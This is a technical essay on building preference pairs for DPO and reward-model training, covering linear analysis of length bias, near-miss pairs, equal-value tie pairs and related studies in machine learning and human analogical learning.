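In the next example, every winner is one unit longer than the loser. In half the pairs, the winner is fully candid and the loser not at all, a difference of (1, 1). In the other half, the winner only hints that the total may be off, a difference of (0.5, 1). The averages are $E[c] = 0.75$, $E[s] = 1$, $E[c^2] = 0.625$, $E[cs] = 0.75$ and $E[s^2] = 1$, and the two equations become

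$$0.625\,w_c + 0.75\,w_s = 0.75$$
$$0.75\,w_c + w_s = 1$$

The solution is (0, 1), so the scorer relies entirely on length, even though the more candid reply won every time.

Now suppose a developer doubles the set by adding one other kind of pair. The near-miss pairs have differences of (1, 0) and (0.5, 0) in equal numbers. The equal-value pairs have a difference of (0, 1) or (0, −1), depending on which reply is randomly labeled the winner. The opposed pairs have differences of (1, −1) and (0.5, −1), again in equal numbers. The last two columns of the table give the scores for two test pairs in which the better reply is one unit shorter. A positive score means the scorer picks the better reply.

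| Training set | Weights (intended, surface) | Test pair (0.5, −1) | Test pair (0.1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded pairs only | (0, 1) | −1 | −1 |
| With near-miss pairs | (12/11, 2/11) | 0.36 | −0.07 |
| With equal-value pairs | (12/11, 1/11) | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| With opposed pairs | (1.2, 0) | 0.6 | 0.12 |

With any of the three additions, the scorer now gets the first test pair right. The second pair is harder because the better reply is only slightly more candid. The scorer trained with near-misses gets it wrong, the one trained with equal-value pairs barely gets it right, and the one trained with opposed pairs gets it right by a wider margin. Dividing the surface weight by the intended weight gives the advantage in candour needed to outweigh one unit of length. This is 1/6 with near-misses, 1/12 with equal-value pairs and zero with opposed pairs.

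Opposed pairs bring both $E[s]$ and $E[cs]$ to zero, so on average length neither predicts the winner nor varies with candour. Equal-value pairs leave $E[s^2]$ at 1 and halve the other four averages, so length varies as much as before but predicts the winner less well. Near-miss pairs halve the averages that involve length and leave $E[c]$ and $E[c^2]$ unchanged. They show that candour wins when length is equal, but they include no case in which length fails to predict the winner.

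If the training set contains only near-misses, every average involving $s$ is zero. The second equation then reads $0 = 0$, which any surface weight satisfies, so training leaves that weight unchanged. A linear scorer that already favoured long replies will keep favouring them to the same degree, even though a person might find perfectly matched pairs the clearest lesson of all. Near-misses are still useful because they can raise the weight on candour until it usually outweighs length, which is half the task.

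The ranking in the table depends on the sizes chosen. If the padding in the equal-value pairs is half a unit, the weights become (6/7, 2/7) and these pairs do worse than near-misses. With two units of padding, the weights are (48/41, 1/41), nearly as good as those from opposed pairs. Adding three opposed pairs for every confounded pair overshoots, giving weights of (36/31, −2/31), which slightly favour short replies. The newer reward models that penalised wordy mathematics answers were biased in the same direction, although nobody has shown that the bias arose this way.

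The result also depends on when training stops. On the confounded set, the approximate equations predict that both weights rise at first, to about (0.4, 0.6), and that the candour weight then falls very slowly. A scorer stopped at that point uses both features and still fails both test pairs. With much longer training, the approximation breaks down. A weight of 1 in these units produces a margin of 2, which is at the edge of where the approximation is tolerable. The labels in the confounded set are never wrong, so under the exact loss, larger weights always lower the loss and the weights never settle. If training continued without limit, the surface weight would approach twice the intended weight on the confounded set, and would become negligible compared with the intended weight on all three enlarged sets. The table is therefore best read as a comparison of scorers whose weights stay fairly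 close to their starting values.

### Why more pairs of the same kind do not help

Copying the confounded set a thousand times changes none of the five averages, so the weights stay at (0, 1). New pairs from the same source also change the weights very little. They make the averages more precise, which brings the weights closer to the same wrong values.

Moya and colleagues prove a theorem about this for a scorer that is applied to a different mix of pairs after training. They split the gap between that scorer and the best possible scorer for the new mix into two parts. One comes from training on a limited sample, and their bound on it shrinks roughly as the inverse square root of the number of pairs, apart from a small remainder due to regularisation. The other comes from the difference between the old mix and the new one, and it remains however many pairs the developer collects from the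 old source.

Moya and colleagues also tested the idea using a small neural network as the scorer, where the linear equations do not strictly apply. Each simulated response had a hidden quality, ten intended features, ten surface features and one more surface feature that served as a shortcut. A fixed random network mixed all of these together, so the scorer never saw the intended features separately. They trained the scorer on sets of 2,000 to 128,000 pairs and measured its accuracy on a reversed-cue test, in which the surface features that had gone with the better response now went with the worse one. Accuracy stayed near 25% at every size, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the scorer had learned to rely mainly on the surface features. Making a quarter of the training pairs equal-value pairs raised the accuracy, as a later section describes.

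Using the shortcut may have been reasonable. According to the listed settings, the intended features were noisy measurements of quality, while the shortcut followed quality closely. Even an ideal learner would rely on the shortcut, because it predicts the better response more accurately than the intended features do. Something similar could happen with candour. If a model has a precise measure of length but only a vague internal measure of whether a reply points out an error, length will add useful information whenever length and candour go together in training.

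The result about data has an important exception. Suppose that judges sometimes choose the worse response, and that their choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula with scores based on the intended features alone. If the scorer can measure those features exactly, and those features do not perfectly determine the surface features, then with the exact loss and unlimited data, the scorer's surface weight does not change. The intended features already account for the judges' choices as well as anything can, and mean bias and leakage cancel. This is consistent with the theorem, under which the surface weight is nonzero only "generically", meaning outside special cases where the two cancel exactly. When Moya and colleagues simulated such judges, reliance on the surface features overshot early in training and then drifted down, but it was still above the predicted level after 15,000 steps.

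So more data can help, but not when the labels or the model's own features fall short of this ideal, as they usually will in practice. The worked example falls short because its labels are never wrong, so length always predicts the winner. Real judges make mistakes, but if they lean towards longer replies when unsure, their mistakes strengthen the link between length and winning.

### How far the linear result applies to language models

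The equations assume small margins, which is the easier of their two assumptions to check. Moya and colleagues checked it in three simulations with linear scorers, each with 10,000 pairs and repeated 30 times. When the margins stayed below 1, the surface weights ended close to the predicted values. In the simulation with judges who used only the intended features, the margins grew past 1 and the weights ended higher than predicted. In the third, the margins went far beyond 1, and the simple formula underestimated the weights. Correcting for how the loss flattens at large margins brought the predicted weights to the right size. The correction multiplies every weight by the same factor, so the proportions between the weights still matched the linear theory.

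Fixed features are a bigger assumption, because training a language model can change its internal representations. The usual way to justify it is to note that a small enough change in the parameters $\theta$ has a nearly linear effect on a model's output $f$:

$$f_\theta(x) \approx f_{\theta_0}(x) + \nabla f_{\theta_0}(x)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0)$$

Here $\theta_0$ stands for the parameters before this stage of training. The gradient $\nabla f_{\theta_0}(x)$ serves as the feature list and stays fixed, but it has one entry per parameter, and no entry is labelled "candour" or "length". The balance equation could still hold for such a list, though a developer couldn't read the result off a small table.

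Whether the approximation holds depends on how far the parameters move. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, add a penalty for moving away from the starting parameters and bound the gap between the model and its linear approximation. Too strong a penalty can make the model worse at its task. They note that fine-tuning without such a penalty does not always behave linearly. Their theorems assume a squared loss rather than the DPO loss, so they support the linear approximation for DPO only indirectly. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) describes earlier work in which fine-tuning behaved linearly only under particular conditions on the prompts and the scale of training, and adds its own check on LLaMA-3-8B.

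A linear approximation can also leave out the distinction a developer wants to teach. *MetaSteer* (2026) approximates the effect of DPO on a choice between two possible next words as a shift of the model's internal state in one fixed direction, whatever the prompt. Under this approximation, training on the near-miss pair about the invoices would make "wrong" more likely than "right" in every conversation, including those where the user has added up the figures correctly. *MetaSteer* notes that a single fixed direction can't represent behaviour that depends on context in arbitrary ways. A linear scorer trained on this pair will contradict every user unless one of its features already records whether the reply agrees with the invoices. Large models may well have such a feature, but the equations assume it.

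The most direct evidence from a language model is the hotel experiment described earlier, in which accuracy fell sharply once the irrelevant details pointed to the worse hotel. The linear theory predicts a drop, though the model had only about a billion parameters and the researchers had made the correlation almost perfect. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) made linear predictions of how much adding one equal-value pair would reduce reliance on surface features, and in a linear scorer their error was only 4.2%. For language models, the paper tests whether the theory picks out useful pairs but doesn't check the predicted amounts.

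Evidence from ordinary chat data is less exact. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, trained Llama-2-7B-Chat with DPO on pairs of its own responses. Another language model then named the three most prominent differences in each of 200 training pairs, and in each of 200 pairs of replies written before and after training. Huang and Goyal had listed 11 relevant features, such as truthfulness, and 21 irrelevant ones, such as sarcasm. Within both groups, the differences that were common in the training pairs were also common between the old and new replies, as one would expect if every difference affects what the model learns. But the match was far from exact. About 42% of the differences in the training pairs were improvements in a relevant feature, compared with about 30% of the differences between the old and new replies.

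## Choosing how similar the two members of a pair should be

If every difference within a pair can affect what a model learns, one remedy is to use pairs with fewer differences. The two replies in a near-miss pair differ only in the feature that makes one better than the other.

The term "near miss" comes from one of the first programs to learn concepts from examples. Winston's 1970 MIT thesis, *Learning Structural Descriptions from Examples*, presents programs that describe scenes made of toy blocks. One concept was an arch, in which two upright blocks hold up a third without touching each other.

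*A Blocks World Learning Example*, a page of lecture notes, describes the procedure in three steps. The program first uses the description of one known arch as its definition. It then compares this definition with other arches and generalises it to include them. For example, an arch with a wedge on top shows that the top block need not be a brick. Finally, the program compares the definition with near misses and restricts it to exclude them. If a near miss matches the arch except that its uprights touch, the program adds the rule that the uprights must not touch.

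A second arch can still be useful if it differs from the first in many ways at once, because the program can relax every feature that varies. A non-example with many differences is much less useful, because any combination of them might be what disqualifies it. With $k$ differences there are $2^k-1$ possible explanations, so a near miss with one difference has one, and a heap of blocks with five has 31.

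The procedure therefore depends on a teacher who already knows what matters. Murdock (1997), summarising a later version of Winston's work, concludes that carefully selected positive and negative examples are enough to teach a concept. DPO never derives a rule from one pair as Winston's program does, but each extra difference within a pair still adds a possible explanation for the win, because all the features that differ share the credit.

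### Near misses in human learning

People seem to benefit from near misses too. Smith and Gentner (2014), in *The Role of Difference-Detection in Learning Contrastive Categories*, cite a 1992 study by Gick and Paterson as evidence that comparing near-miss cases improves learning. They say near misses help because even novices can align them easily, and few other differences then compete for attention.

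Gentner, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Rapid Learning in a Children's Museum via Analogical Comparison*, tested this at a museum in Chicago where families build model skyscrapers. The buildings often wobbled because few children knew that a diagonal brace stiffens a frame. (A square can lean over into a rhombus, but a triangle can't change shape unless one of its sides changes length.)

Gentner and colleagues randomly assigned children aged six to eight to three groups. One group compared two model buildings that were identical except that one had diagonal braces where the other had horizontal pieces. Another group compared a braced and an unbraced building that also differed in width and in whether beams stuck out. Each child in these two groups guessed which building was stronger and then wiggled them to find out, which took two or three minutes. The third group did not compare any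 buildings.

The children then built a skyscraper with their families. Among the children who were filmed, 8 of the 30 who had seen the closely matched pair placed a diagonal brace without help, as did 12 of the 31 who had seen the loosely matched pair and 2 of the 30 who had made no comparison. The difference between the two groups that saw a pair was not significant.

Afterwards, each of 110 children worked alone to steady a wobbly frame with one beam. This time, children who had compared the closely matched pair had higher odds of placing the beam diagonally. Allowing for age and sex, their odds were about 2.7 times as high as for children who had compared the loosely matched pair and 4.4 times as high as for those who had made no comparison. Comparing the loosely matched pair was not reliably better than making no comparison.

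Gentner and colleagues consider the repair task the purer measure because no parents were there to help. Parents' help may also be why children given the looser pair did well earlier. In that group, ten of the twelve children who placed a brace did so after a parent had used a word such as "diagonal" or "tilt", compared with two of the eight in the closely matched group. These numbers are small, but a looser pair may work if somebody draws attention to the difference.

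However, the near miss may have taught something narrow. Its advantage appeared only when children had to fix a small frame that had no brace, a task close to what they had just seen. Gentner and colleagues acknowledge that the children may have gained only a limited sense of what diagonals do in model buildings.

The looser pair also contained more differences, so it may have been distracting rather than hard to align. Gentner and colleagues can't rule this out, though they cite experiments with adults in which easily aligned pairs kept their advantage even when participants had no choice of which difference to look for. The two explanations imply different results for models. Having fewer differences should help even a linear scorer, because training divides the credit among fewer features, whereas easier alignment should help only a learner that aligns the two replies.

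Some distinctions have no convenient near miss. Smith and Gentner studied positive feedback, in which a change amplifies itself, and negative feedback, in which a change sets off a correction, as in a thermostat. Examples of the two are usually only moderately similar. Participants compared contrasting cases, listed differences and then classified new cases. Aligning the cases first changed the kinds of differences people noticed, which predicted how well they classified. A less similar pair can therefore teach people who take the extra step of aligning the two cases, but DPO has no step in which a model would do this.

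If these results apply to preference pairs, a model should learn candour better from closely matched replies than from loosely matched ones, provided that the preferred replies are equally good in both cases.

### Making near-miss replies by rewriting

Two independently written replies usually differ in many ways, so developers who want a near miss have a language model edit an existing reply. One prompt in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) gives the model a question, two replies with their scores, and an attribute that may explain the gap in scores. The model must improve the lower-scoring reply on that attribute without changing anything else.

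Editors don't always follow instructions, so it helps to make several versions and select one. *RePair* (2026) describes this approach for search systems, starting with a result that the system wrongly returned as a match. An editor then produces several versions, each meant to change only what made the result wrong, and one of them becomes the training example.

An editor can make a pair by improving a weak response or by damaging a good one. Srivastava and colleagues do both in their method, Crome. They start with about 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a widely used preference collection. For each question, a language model names five attributes that determine the quality of an answer. It then writes versions of the rejected response that each improve one attribute, and versions of the preferred response that each damage one. Each version forms a new pair with the response it came from.

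Crome also adds pairs labeled as ties, which it makes by taking two responses to one question and attaching them to an unrelated question, so that neither is relevant. A reward model trained on the original pairs then filters all the new pairs and removes those where its predicted probability is within 0.2 of the label. The final training set is about 3.5 times as large as the original.

Srivastava and colleagues tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench, where a model must pick the better of two responses. They compared Crome with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier method that adds pairs containing responses to other questions. Some of their reward models read both responses together and choose one, while others score each response separately with the Bradley-Terry model.

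| Accuracy on RewardBench (%) | Original pairs only | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, reads both | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B, separate scores | 79.1 | 83.5 | 85.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reads both | 78.2 | 82.0 | 83.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, separate scores | 72.7 | 78.2 | 80.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B, reads both | 53.8 | 66.2 | 70.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B, separate scores | 65.5 | 67.0 | 72.5 |

Crome's largest gains over RRM were mostly in safety and reasoning. It did worse than RRM on difficult chat questions in three of the six rows.

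The first Gemma-2-9B model also shows the pattern expected if Crome reduces reliance on surface features. On unseen pairs from UltraFeedback, it scored 74.0%, slightly below the 74.6% from ordinary training. On reWordBench, which rewords or clutters the RewardBench texts while mostly keeping their meaning, it scored 72.7%, compared with 60.0% from ordinary training. Surface features that help on UltraFeedback pairs would help much less on reWordBench.

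But near misses alone were not enough. When Srivastava and colleagues left out the equal-value pairs, the reward model did worse than every version that included some. This fits the linear analysis, in which near misses weaken the link between length and winning but include no case that breaks it.

Crome also doesn't show that its gain came from the similarity of its pairs. Srivastava and colleagues did not train a version on equally good pairs that were less alike, so some of the gain may have come from having more data about quality.

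### Does a closer match help?

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, come closer to testing similarity. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer 32,000 prompts, then used GPT-4-turbo, a stronger model, to improve each answer with minimal changes. They paired each original with its revision and treated the revision as the preferred answer. They call this method CLAIR.

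Three other sets used the same prompts. In the first, GPT-4-turbo wrote a fresh answer, which automatically counted as better than Llama's. In the second, Llama answered twice and GPT-4-turbo picked the better answer. The third used existing answers from other models and existing judgements of those answers.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama on each set with several methods, including DPO and their own APO-zero. DPO only requires the winner's probability to rise relative to the loser's, so both probabilities can fall. APO-zero pushes the winner's probability up and the loser's down. The table gives the largest improvement reached during training, measured on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers. "Overlap" is the share of a pair's distinct tokens that occur in both replies, averaged over pairs.

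| Training pairs | Overlap | DPO, June version | DPO, August version | APO-zero, June version | APO-zero, August version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama's answer, minimally revised (CLAIR) | 43% | +0.55 | +5.05 | +7.65 | +5.95 |
| Two answers by Llama | 39% | +4.00 | +5.20 | +4.65 | +5.35 |
| Fresh answer by GPT-4-turbo | 24% | −5.00 | −3.10 | −1.70 | −4.85 |
| Answers by other models | 18% | +1.10 | +4.30 | +0.80 | +4.65 |

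The most useful comparison is between the revised and the fresh answers, because in both sets GPT-4-turbo wrote the winners and Llama wrote the losers. The revised answers did better by 5.6 to 10.8 points.

Worse winners probably don't explain this gap. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also trained Llama to imitate the winners without using the losers. Imitating the fresh answers raised its scores by 2.45 and 5.05 points, compared with 0.65 and 2.70 for the revised ones. The fresh answers were evidently good enough to learn from, so the harm seems to have come from contrasting them with Llama's answers, from which they differed in many irrelevant ways.

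The other rows support the prediction less well. Under DPO, the two answers by Llama matched or beat the revisions, even though they overlapped slightly less. The answers by other models overlapped least and still did better than GPT-4-turbo's fresh answers. Factors other than similarity also matter, and the benefit of similarity may depend on the training method.

CLAIR pairs are also only loosely near misses. GPT-4-turbo was instructed to improve clarity, correctness and engagement together, and fewer than half of the distinct tokens in a pair occur in both replies. In one example, Llama had miscounted the Paris restaurants in a table. The revision corrects the count but also adds remarks about Paris as a culinary capital.

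MixEval-Hard measures knowledge and reasoning, so it can't show whether a model relies on surface features. The trained models' answer length is a warning sign. Llama's answers were on average 966 characters longer after DPO on the CLAIR pairs, but only 341 characters longer after DPO on pairs of its own answers.

### Could better winners explain the gains?

In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that contrast helps mostly because many methods that widen the gap between winner and loser also produce better winners.

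Their theory concerns the response distribution that minimises the DPO loss:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the distributions from which the winners and losers are drawn. Training makes a response more likely if it is more typical of winners than of losers. Making bad losers even worse, in ways never seen in winners, adds little because it hardly changes the ratio $\pi_w/\pi_l$ for good responses.

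To test this, Pan and colleagues used a reward model to grade the responses to each prompt, then built training sets that differed in the quality of their winning and losing responses. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on each set and measured how often a judge preferred its answers on AlpacaEval 2, correcting for length. Using better winners while keeping the quality gap similar raised the score by 7.1 to 8.7 points, whereas widening the gap with the same winners raised it by only 0.8 to 1.4.

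The conclusion holds after adjusting for the different sizes of these changes. Each extra point of winner quality on the grading model's scale went with a gain of about 2.3 to 4.0 points, while each extra point of gap went with a gain of about 0.3 to 0.9 points.

This result limits what we can conclude from CLAIR. GPT-4-turbo's revisions were probably better than Llama's winners, which may account for some of CLAIR's advantage over Llama's own pairs under APO-zero. That difference in quality doesn't explain why the revisions did so much better than GPT-4-turbo's fresh answers.

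Pan and colleagues varied quality rather than similarity, and two similar replies can differ greatly in quality. In the reply about the invoices, changing "wrong" to "right" and 505 to 445 barely alters the text but makes a correct answer useless. (A later section covers the separate problems that pairs with small quality margins cause in DPO, including a fall in the winner's probability.) The formula also assumes that winners and losers are drawn independently, whereas in a near-miss pair one reply is an edit of the other.

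Getting a good preferred reply should come before choosing the rejected one. One way is to start with an excellent reply and make a worse version of it as the rejected one. If an editor improves a weak reply instead, the preferred reply is only as good as the editor can make it, but the rejected reply is a mistake the model really makes.

### What the worse reply should have in common with the better one

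Experiments on other kinds of training give some guidance on which similarities matter. In *Learning to Make Analogies by Contrasting Abstract Relational Structure*, Hill, Santoro and colleagues (2019) trained networks on visual puzzles. Each puzzle showed three images that followed a rule, such as a steadily rising number of shapes, and below them two images that began a second sequence. The network had to choose which of four images continued the second sequence by the same rule, which might apply to the colour of lines instead.

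In ordinary training, the wrong candidates varied the same property as the correct one but had random values. In contrastive training, each wrong candidate completed the second sequence by a different rule. Hill and colleagues then tested both networks on new combinations of properties, using the contrastive kind of wrong candidates. The network trained by contrast got 83% right, and the other got 58%.

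Hill and colleagues showed why in another test, where they hid the first sequence, which is needed to work out which rule applies. A network could still reach 97% accuracy on the ordinary puzzles, so the candidate answers themselves contained clues to the correct one. On the contrastive puzzles it reached only 32%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

The wrong candidates in ordinary training already looked plausible, but a useful wrong answer also had to be the right answer to a different puzzle. The rejected reply about the invoices, "The total is right," meets this condition because it would be correct if the figures added up to 445. A rejected reply with a random total would not meet it, and a model might learn to spot such a reply without checking the invoices.

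After contrastive training, the network did somewhat worse on puzzles with ordinary wrong candidates, though mixing both kinds of candidates in training largely fixed this. The networks were trained from scratch to choose among four images, so the result applies to preference pairs only by analogy.

Results from text classification are less encouraging. From about 2020, researchers trained models on counterfactually augmented data, which combines labelled examples with copies that people have edited as little as possible to change the label. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, found that the edited examples helped models with text from new sources, but no more than the same number of ordinary examples did.

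*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) explains how training on pairs that differ by a small edit can lead a model to miss other differences. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. If a lady's two children are eating a pizza, it follows that two children are eating something. Changing "eating" to "drinking" in the second sentence makes it contradict the first. A model trained on many such edits may learn to check only the verb and then miss a change from two children to three.

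They showed this by training models on one type of edit at a time. A model trained on examples in which people had only inserted words scored 79.3% on new insertions, compared with 74.9% for a model trained on equally many ordinary examples. But it did worse than the ordinary model when the edit replaced a word (67.8% against 75.2%) or changed a negation (55.0% against 69.3%). With the number of examples fixed, including more types of edit improved accuracy on text from other sources.

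A set of near misses can therefore isolate one relevant feature precisely but leave out the others. Joshi and He prove that, for a linear classifier, an unedited relevant feature becomes indistinguishable from a surface feature. In the linear version of DPO, such a feature keeps its starting weight because it never differs within a pair. If every near miss about a spreadsheet changes only the verdict and the total, training won't directly teach a model to say which row the formula missed.

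Later work tried looser edits. *CORE* (Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues, 2022) guided the editor with passages of naturally occurring text, and found that the resulting edits were more varied and improved generalisation more than other methods of adding data did. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) reports that models trained on freer, more natural rewrites classified the sentiment of text from new sources better than models trained on minimal edits.

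Both results come from classifiers, which learn from each text separately, so they don't necessarily count against using near misses in DPO. DPO subtracts one reply's terms from the other's, so a close match within each pair can help it more than it helps a classifier. The results do suggest that the edits should vary across the set, even if each pair stays close.

### The traces that rewriting leaves

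An edit can also introduce its own surface features. Joshi and He found that people often produced a contradiction by adding a word such as "not", which strengthened an existing link in the data between negation and contradiction. On two test sets whose sentences contained a negation but no contradiction, models trained on the edited data scored about eight percentage points below models trained on ordinary data.

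Language models also make unintended changes when they edit text. Srivastava and colleagues cite earlier work in which models asked to change one attribute also made the text more formal or removed its HTML tags. In one of their own examples, an answer about the causes of global warming was edited to be less clear. The edited version omits the sentence explaining how greenhouse gases trap heat, along with an example about forests. The clearer answer is therefore also longer, so the pair confounds clarity with length.

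In the same example, the model that chose the attributes of quality included format and conciseness alongside accuracy, completeness and clarity. A developer who regards format as a surface feature would have to remove it from the list, or the new pairs would teach the model being trained to favor it.

Srivastava and colleagues prove that ideal edits would let a reward model find the relevant attributes even among very many surface features. Their proof assumes that editing a relevant attribute leaves every surface feature unchanged. In practice some surface features do change, which is one reason the researchers add equal-value pairs.

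The editor's style is also a surface feature, because if an editor writes every winner and none of the losers, its phrasing distinguishes the two in every pair. In the linear analysis, a model can learn this constant difference instead of candour. The OLMo results described earlier, where a large model wrote the winners and a small model wrote the losers, show that such a difference can matter in practice.

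Having the editor improve weak replies in some pairs and damage good ones in others reduces the problem. The edited reply then wins in the first case and loses in the second, so the editor's style no longer predicts the winner on average. The style can still be somewhat informative if the improvements are larger than the damage, because edited replies then win by more than they lose by. A developer could also have the editor rewrite both replies so that both have its style.

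### Making and checking a near-miss pair

In the example of the user with the spreadsheet, the developer first describes the intended feature precisely enough that two people would agree on whether a reply has it. Here, the reply must say that the claimed total conflicts with the invoices. The developer then writes or selects the best candid reply, such as "The total is wrong. The four invoices come to 505."

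Next, an editor drafts several rejected replies, with instructions to remove the candour and change nothing else. Most drafts will have some other fault.

| Draft of the rejected reply | Problem |
|---|---|
| "The total is right. The four invoices come to 505." | The reply contradicts the user's figure while approving it, so inconsistency could also explain why it loses |
| "The total is right." | It is six words shorter than the winner |
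| "Great job! The total is right. The four invoices come to 445." | It adds praise |
| "The total is right. The four invoices come to 445." | None of the above |

The last draft changes two words, and a reply that endorses the mistake needs both changes to be coherent. Someone who did not write the drafts should confirm that the winner is better and say why. If they cite politeness or detail, the pair needs another edit. A simple script can also check the sum.

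For about half of the pairs, it makes sense to start instead with a mistaken reply from the model and correct it. Once the set is complete, the developer can check both formatting and length for mean bias and leakage.

A restyling test can reveal that a reward model depends on features nobody thought to measure. *DynaCF* (2026) describes rewriting the preferred response in a plainer style, with the same content, and scoring it again against the unchanged rejected response. If the model now scores the rejected response higher, it was relying on the style. In the invoice example, the restyled response might read "The invoices add up to 505, so 445 is incorrect."

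The last check adapts the test that Hill and colleagues used. It hides the spreadsheet and the user's message and asks whether a model can learn to pick the winner from the replies alone. With the pair above it can, because "wrong" always beats "right". The remedy is a second prompt in which the third invoice is 180 instead of 240. The four invoices now come to 445, the user is right, and the same two replies change places:

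| Invoices | User's total | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120, 85, 240, 60 | 445 | "The total is wrong. The four invoices come to 505." | "The total is right. The four invoices come to 445." |
| 120, 85, 180, 60 | 445 | "The total is right. The four invoices come to 445." | "The total is wrong. The four invoices come to 505." |

Each reply is preferred in one pair and rejected in the other, so a model without access to the invoices can do no better than chance. The linear analysis predicts that every feature of the replies alone, including length, tone and any trace of the editor, will cancel because its differences in the two pairs are opposite, leaving only features that relate a reply to the invoices. This applies only when the prompt determines which reply is better. A muddled explanation is muddled whatever the user asked, so pairs about clarity still depend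 on careful editing in both directions.

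## Adding pairs that look different but are equally good

Near-miss pairs can teach a model to prefer the more candid of two equally long replies, but they don't change any existing preference for long replies. Equal-value pairs do affect that preference, because they vary the length and keep candour the same. In the invoice example, both replies point out the error, but one is padded. People can learn a lot from comparing two examples of the same thing, so such a pair may be useful as preference data even though neither reply is better.

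### What people learn from two examples of the same thing

In a well-known puzzle, people must work out how to destroy an inoperable tumour when radiation strong enough to kill it would also kill the healthy tissue around it. The answer is to aim several weak beams at the tumour from different directions. About 10% of people think of this unaided. After reading a story in which soldiers converge on a fort, about 30% do, so most readers don't apply the story to the puzzle.

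In *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, Gick and Holyoak (1983) gave some people two stories with this solution, such as the one about the fort and another about fighting a fire. According to Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), people who read two stories solved the problem significantly more often than people who read one. They did better even before anyone hinted that the stories were relevant, so a second example helped them notice the analogy for themselves.

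People learn more from two examples when they compare them. In *Analogical Encoding Facilitates Knowledge Transfer in Negotiation* (Loewenstein, Thompson and Gentner, 1999), business students received two cases that illustrated the same strategy. Students who drew an analogy between the cases were nearly three times as likely to use the strategy in their own negotiations as students who received the same cases separately. A later experiment with teams, in *Analogical Learning in Negotiation Teams* (Loewenstein, Thompson and Gentner, 2003), found that analysing the cases separately was no better than no training. *Learning and Transfer* (Gentner, Loewenstein and Thompson, 2003) reports that more help with the comparison also led to more transfer.

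Christie and Gentner (2010), in *Where Hypotheses Come From*, found a similar effect in three- and four-year-olds. They showed each child a picture, such as a black cat directly above an otherwise identical white cat, and called it a "jiggy". The child then had to choose another jiggy from two pictures. One showed new animals in the same arrangement, such as a black bird above a white bird. The other showed an animal from the first picture in a different arrangement.

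| What the children saw first | Number of children | Choices that matched the arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| One example | 28 | 14% |
| Two examples together, with an invitation to compare them | 28 | 60% |
| Two examples one after the other, with other pictures in between | 24 | 13% |

Comparison made a large difference, but the average of 60% is not reliably above the 50% expected from guessing. The children were split, with 12 of the 28 who compared two examples choosing the arrangement at least seven times out of eight. The children who saw the examples one after the other were also not invited to compare them, so we can't tell from the table whether seeing the examples together or being invited to compare them mattered more.

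The two examples also need to differ enough. In *How close is too close?*, Namy, Gentner and Clepper (2007) had four-year-olds compare either two similar members of a category or two nearly identical ones. The children who compared similar members then grouped objects by category, while those who compared nearly identical ones grouped them by appearance.

### What each kind of pair rules out

Extra differences are useful in a same-category pair, but they make a near miss ambiguous. If two things differ in five features and still belong to the same category, the only possible explanation is that none of the five matters. In a near miss, five differences leave 31 possible explanations, as the count for Winston's program showed. With a single difference, either kind of pair shows whether that feature matters.

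People don't always use this information well. In *Category Learning from Equivalence Constraints*, Hammer and colleagues (2009) compared same-category pairs with different-category pairs that carried the same amount of information. Most people learned reasonably well from the same-category pairs. Only some learned from the different-category pairs, but those who did were very accurate. Once told how to use the different-category pairs, everyone did well with them.

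Two replies can differ in features that matter and still be equally good, for example when one is clearer and the other more complete. The counting assumes this can't happen, because it assumes that changing any feature that matters also changes the category. A judgement that two replies are equally good therefore shows that every difference between them is irrelevant only if the replies match on each intended feature separately.

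### How random labels shrink a surface weight

Moya and colleagues use a method they call tie training. The developer finds two responses that are equally good but differ in surface features, randomly marks one as the winner, and adds the pair to the ordinary preference pairs. The DPO loss stays the same.

It may seem that random labels can't teach anything, since they push the model one way as often as the other. But the pushes differ in size. Suppose a linear scorer gives the padded reply about the invoices a score $m$ points higher than the concise one. If the coin makes the concise reply the winner, the step lowers this lead with a strength of $\sigma(m)$. If the coin makes the padded reply the winner, the step raises the lead with a strength of only $1-\sigma(m)$, because the scorer already agreed with the label. The average downward push is

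$$\tfrac12\,\sigma(m) - \tfrac12\,\big(1-\sigma(m)\big) = \sigma(m) - \tfrac12$$

With a lead of 2 points, the two pushes are 0.88 down and 0.12 up, which average 0.38 down. The average push shrinks to zero as the lead does. If the scorer favours the concise reply instead, $m$ is negative and the average push goes the other way, so ties always pull the two scores together.

Ties don't directly change the weight on candour, because both replies are equally candid, but they can change it indirectly. Once length counts for less, the scorer has to rely more on candour to fit the ordinary pairs. In a simulation with five intended and five surface features, Moya and colleagues calculated the intended weights that training would have produced without the surface features. Adding ties shrank the gap between these and the actual weights to about a fifth of its original size.

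The labels have to be random. If a developer always marked the concise reply as the winner, the scorer would learn to favour short replies. When there are few ties, random labels can still be uneven by chance. Including every tie twice, once with each reply as the winner, avoids that.

Moya and colleagues also give an upper limit on how much of the surface weight remains:

$$\frac{\text{surface weight with ties}}{\text{surface weight without ties}} \;\le\; \frac{\alpha\,v_o}{\alpha\,v_o + (1-\alpha)\,v_t}$$

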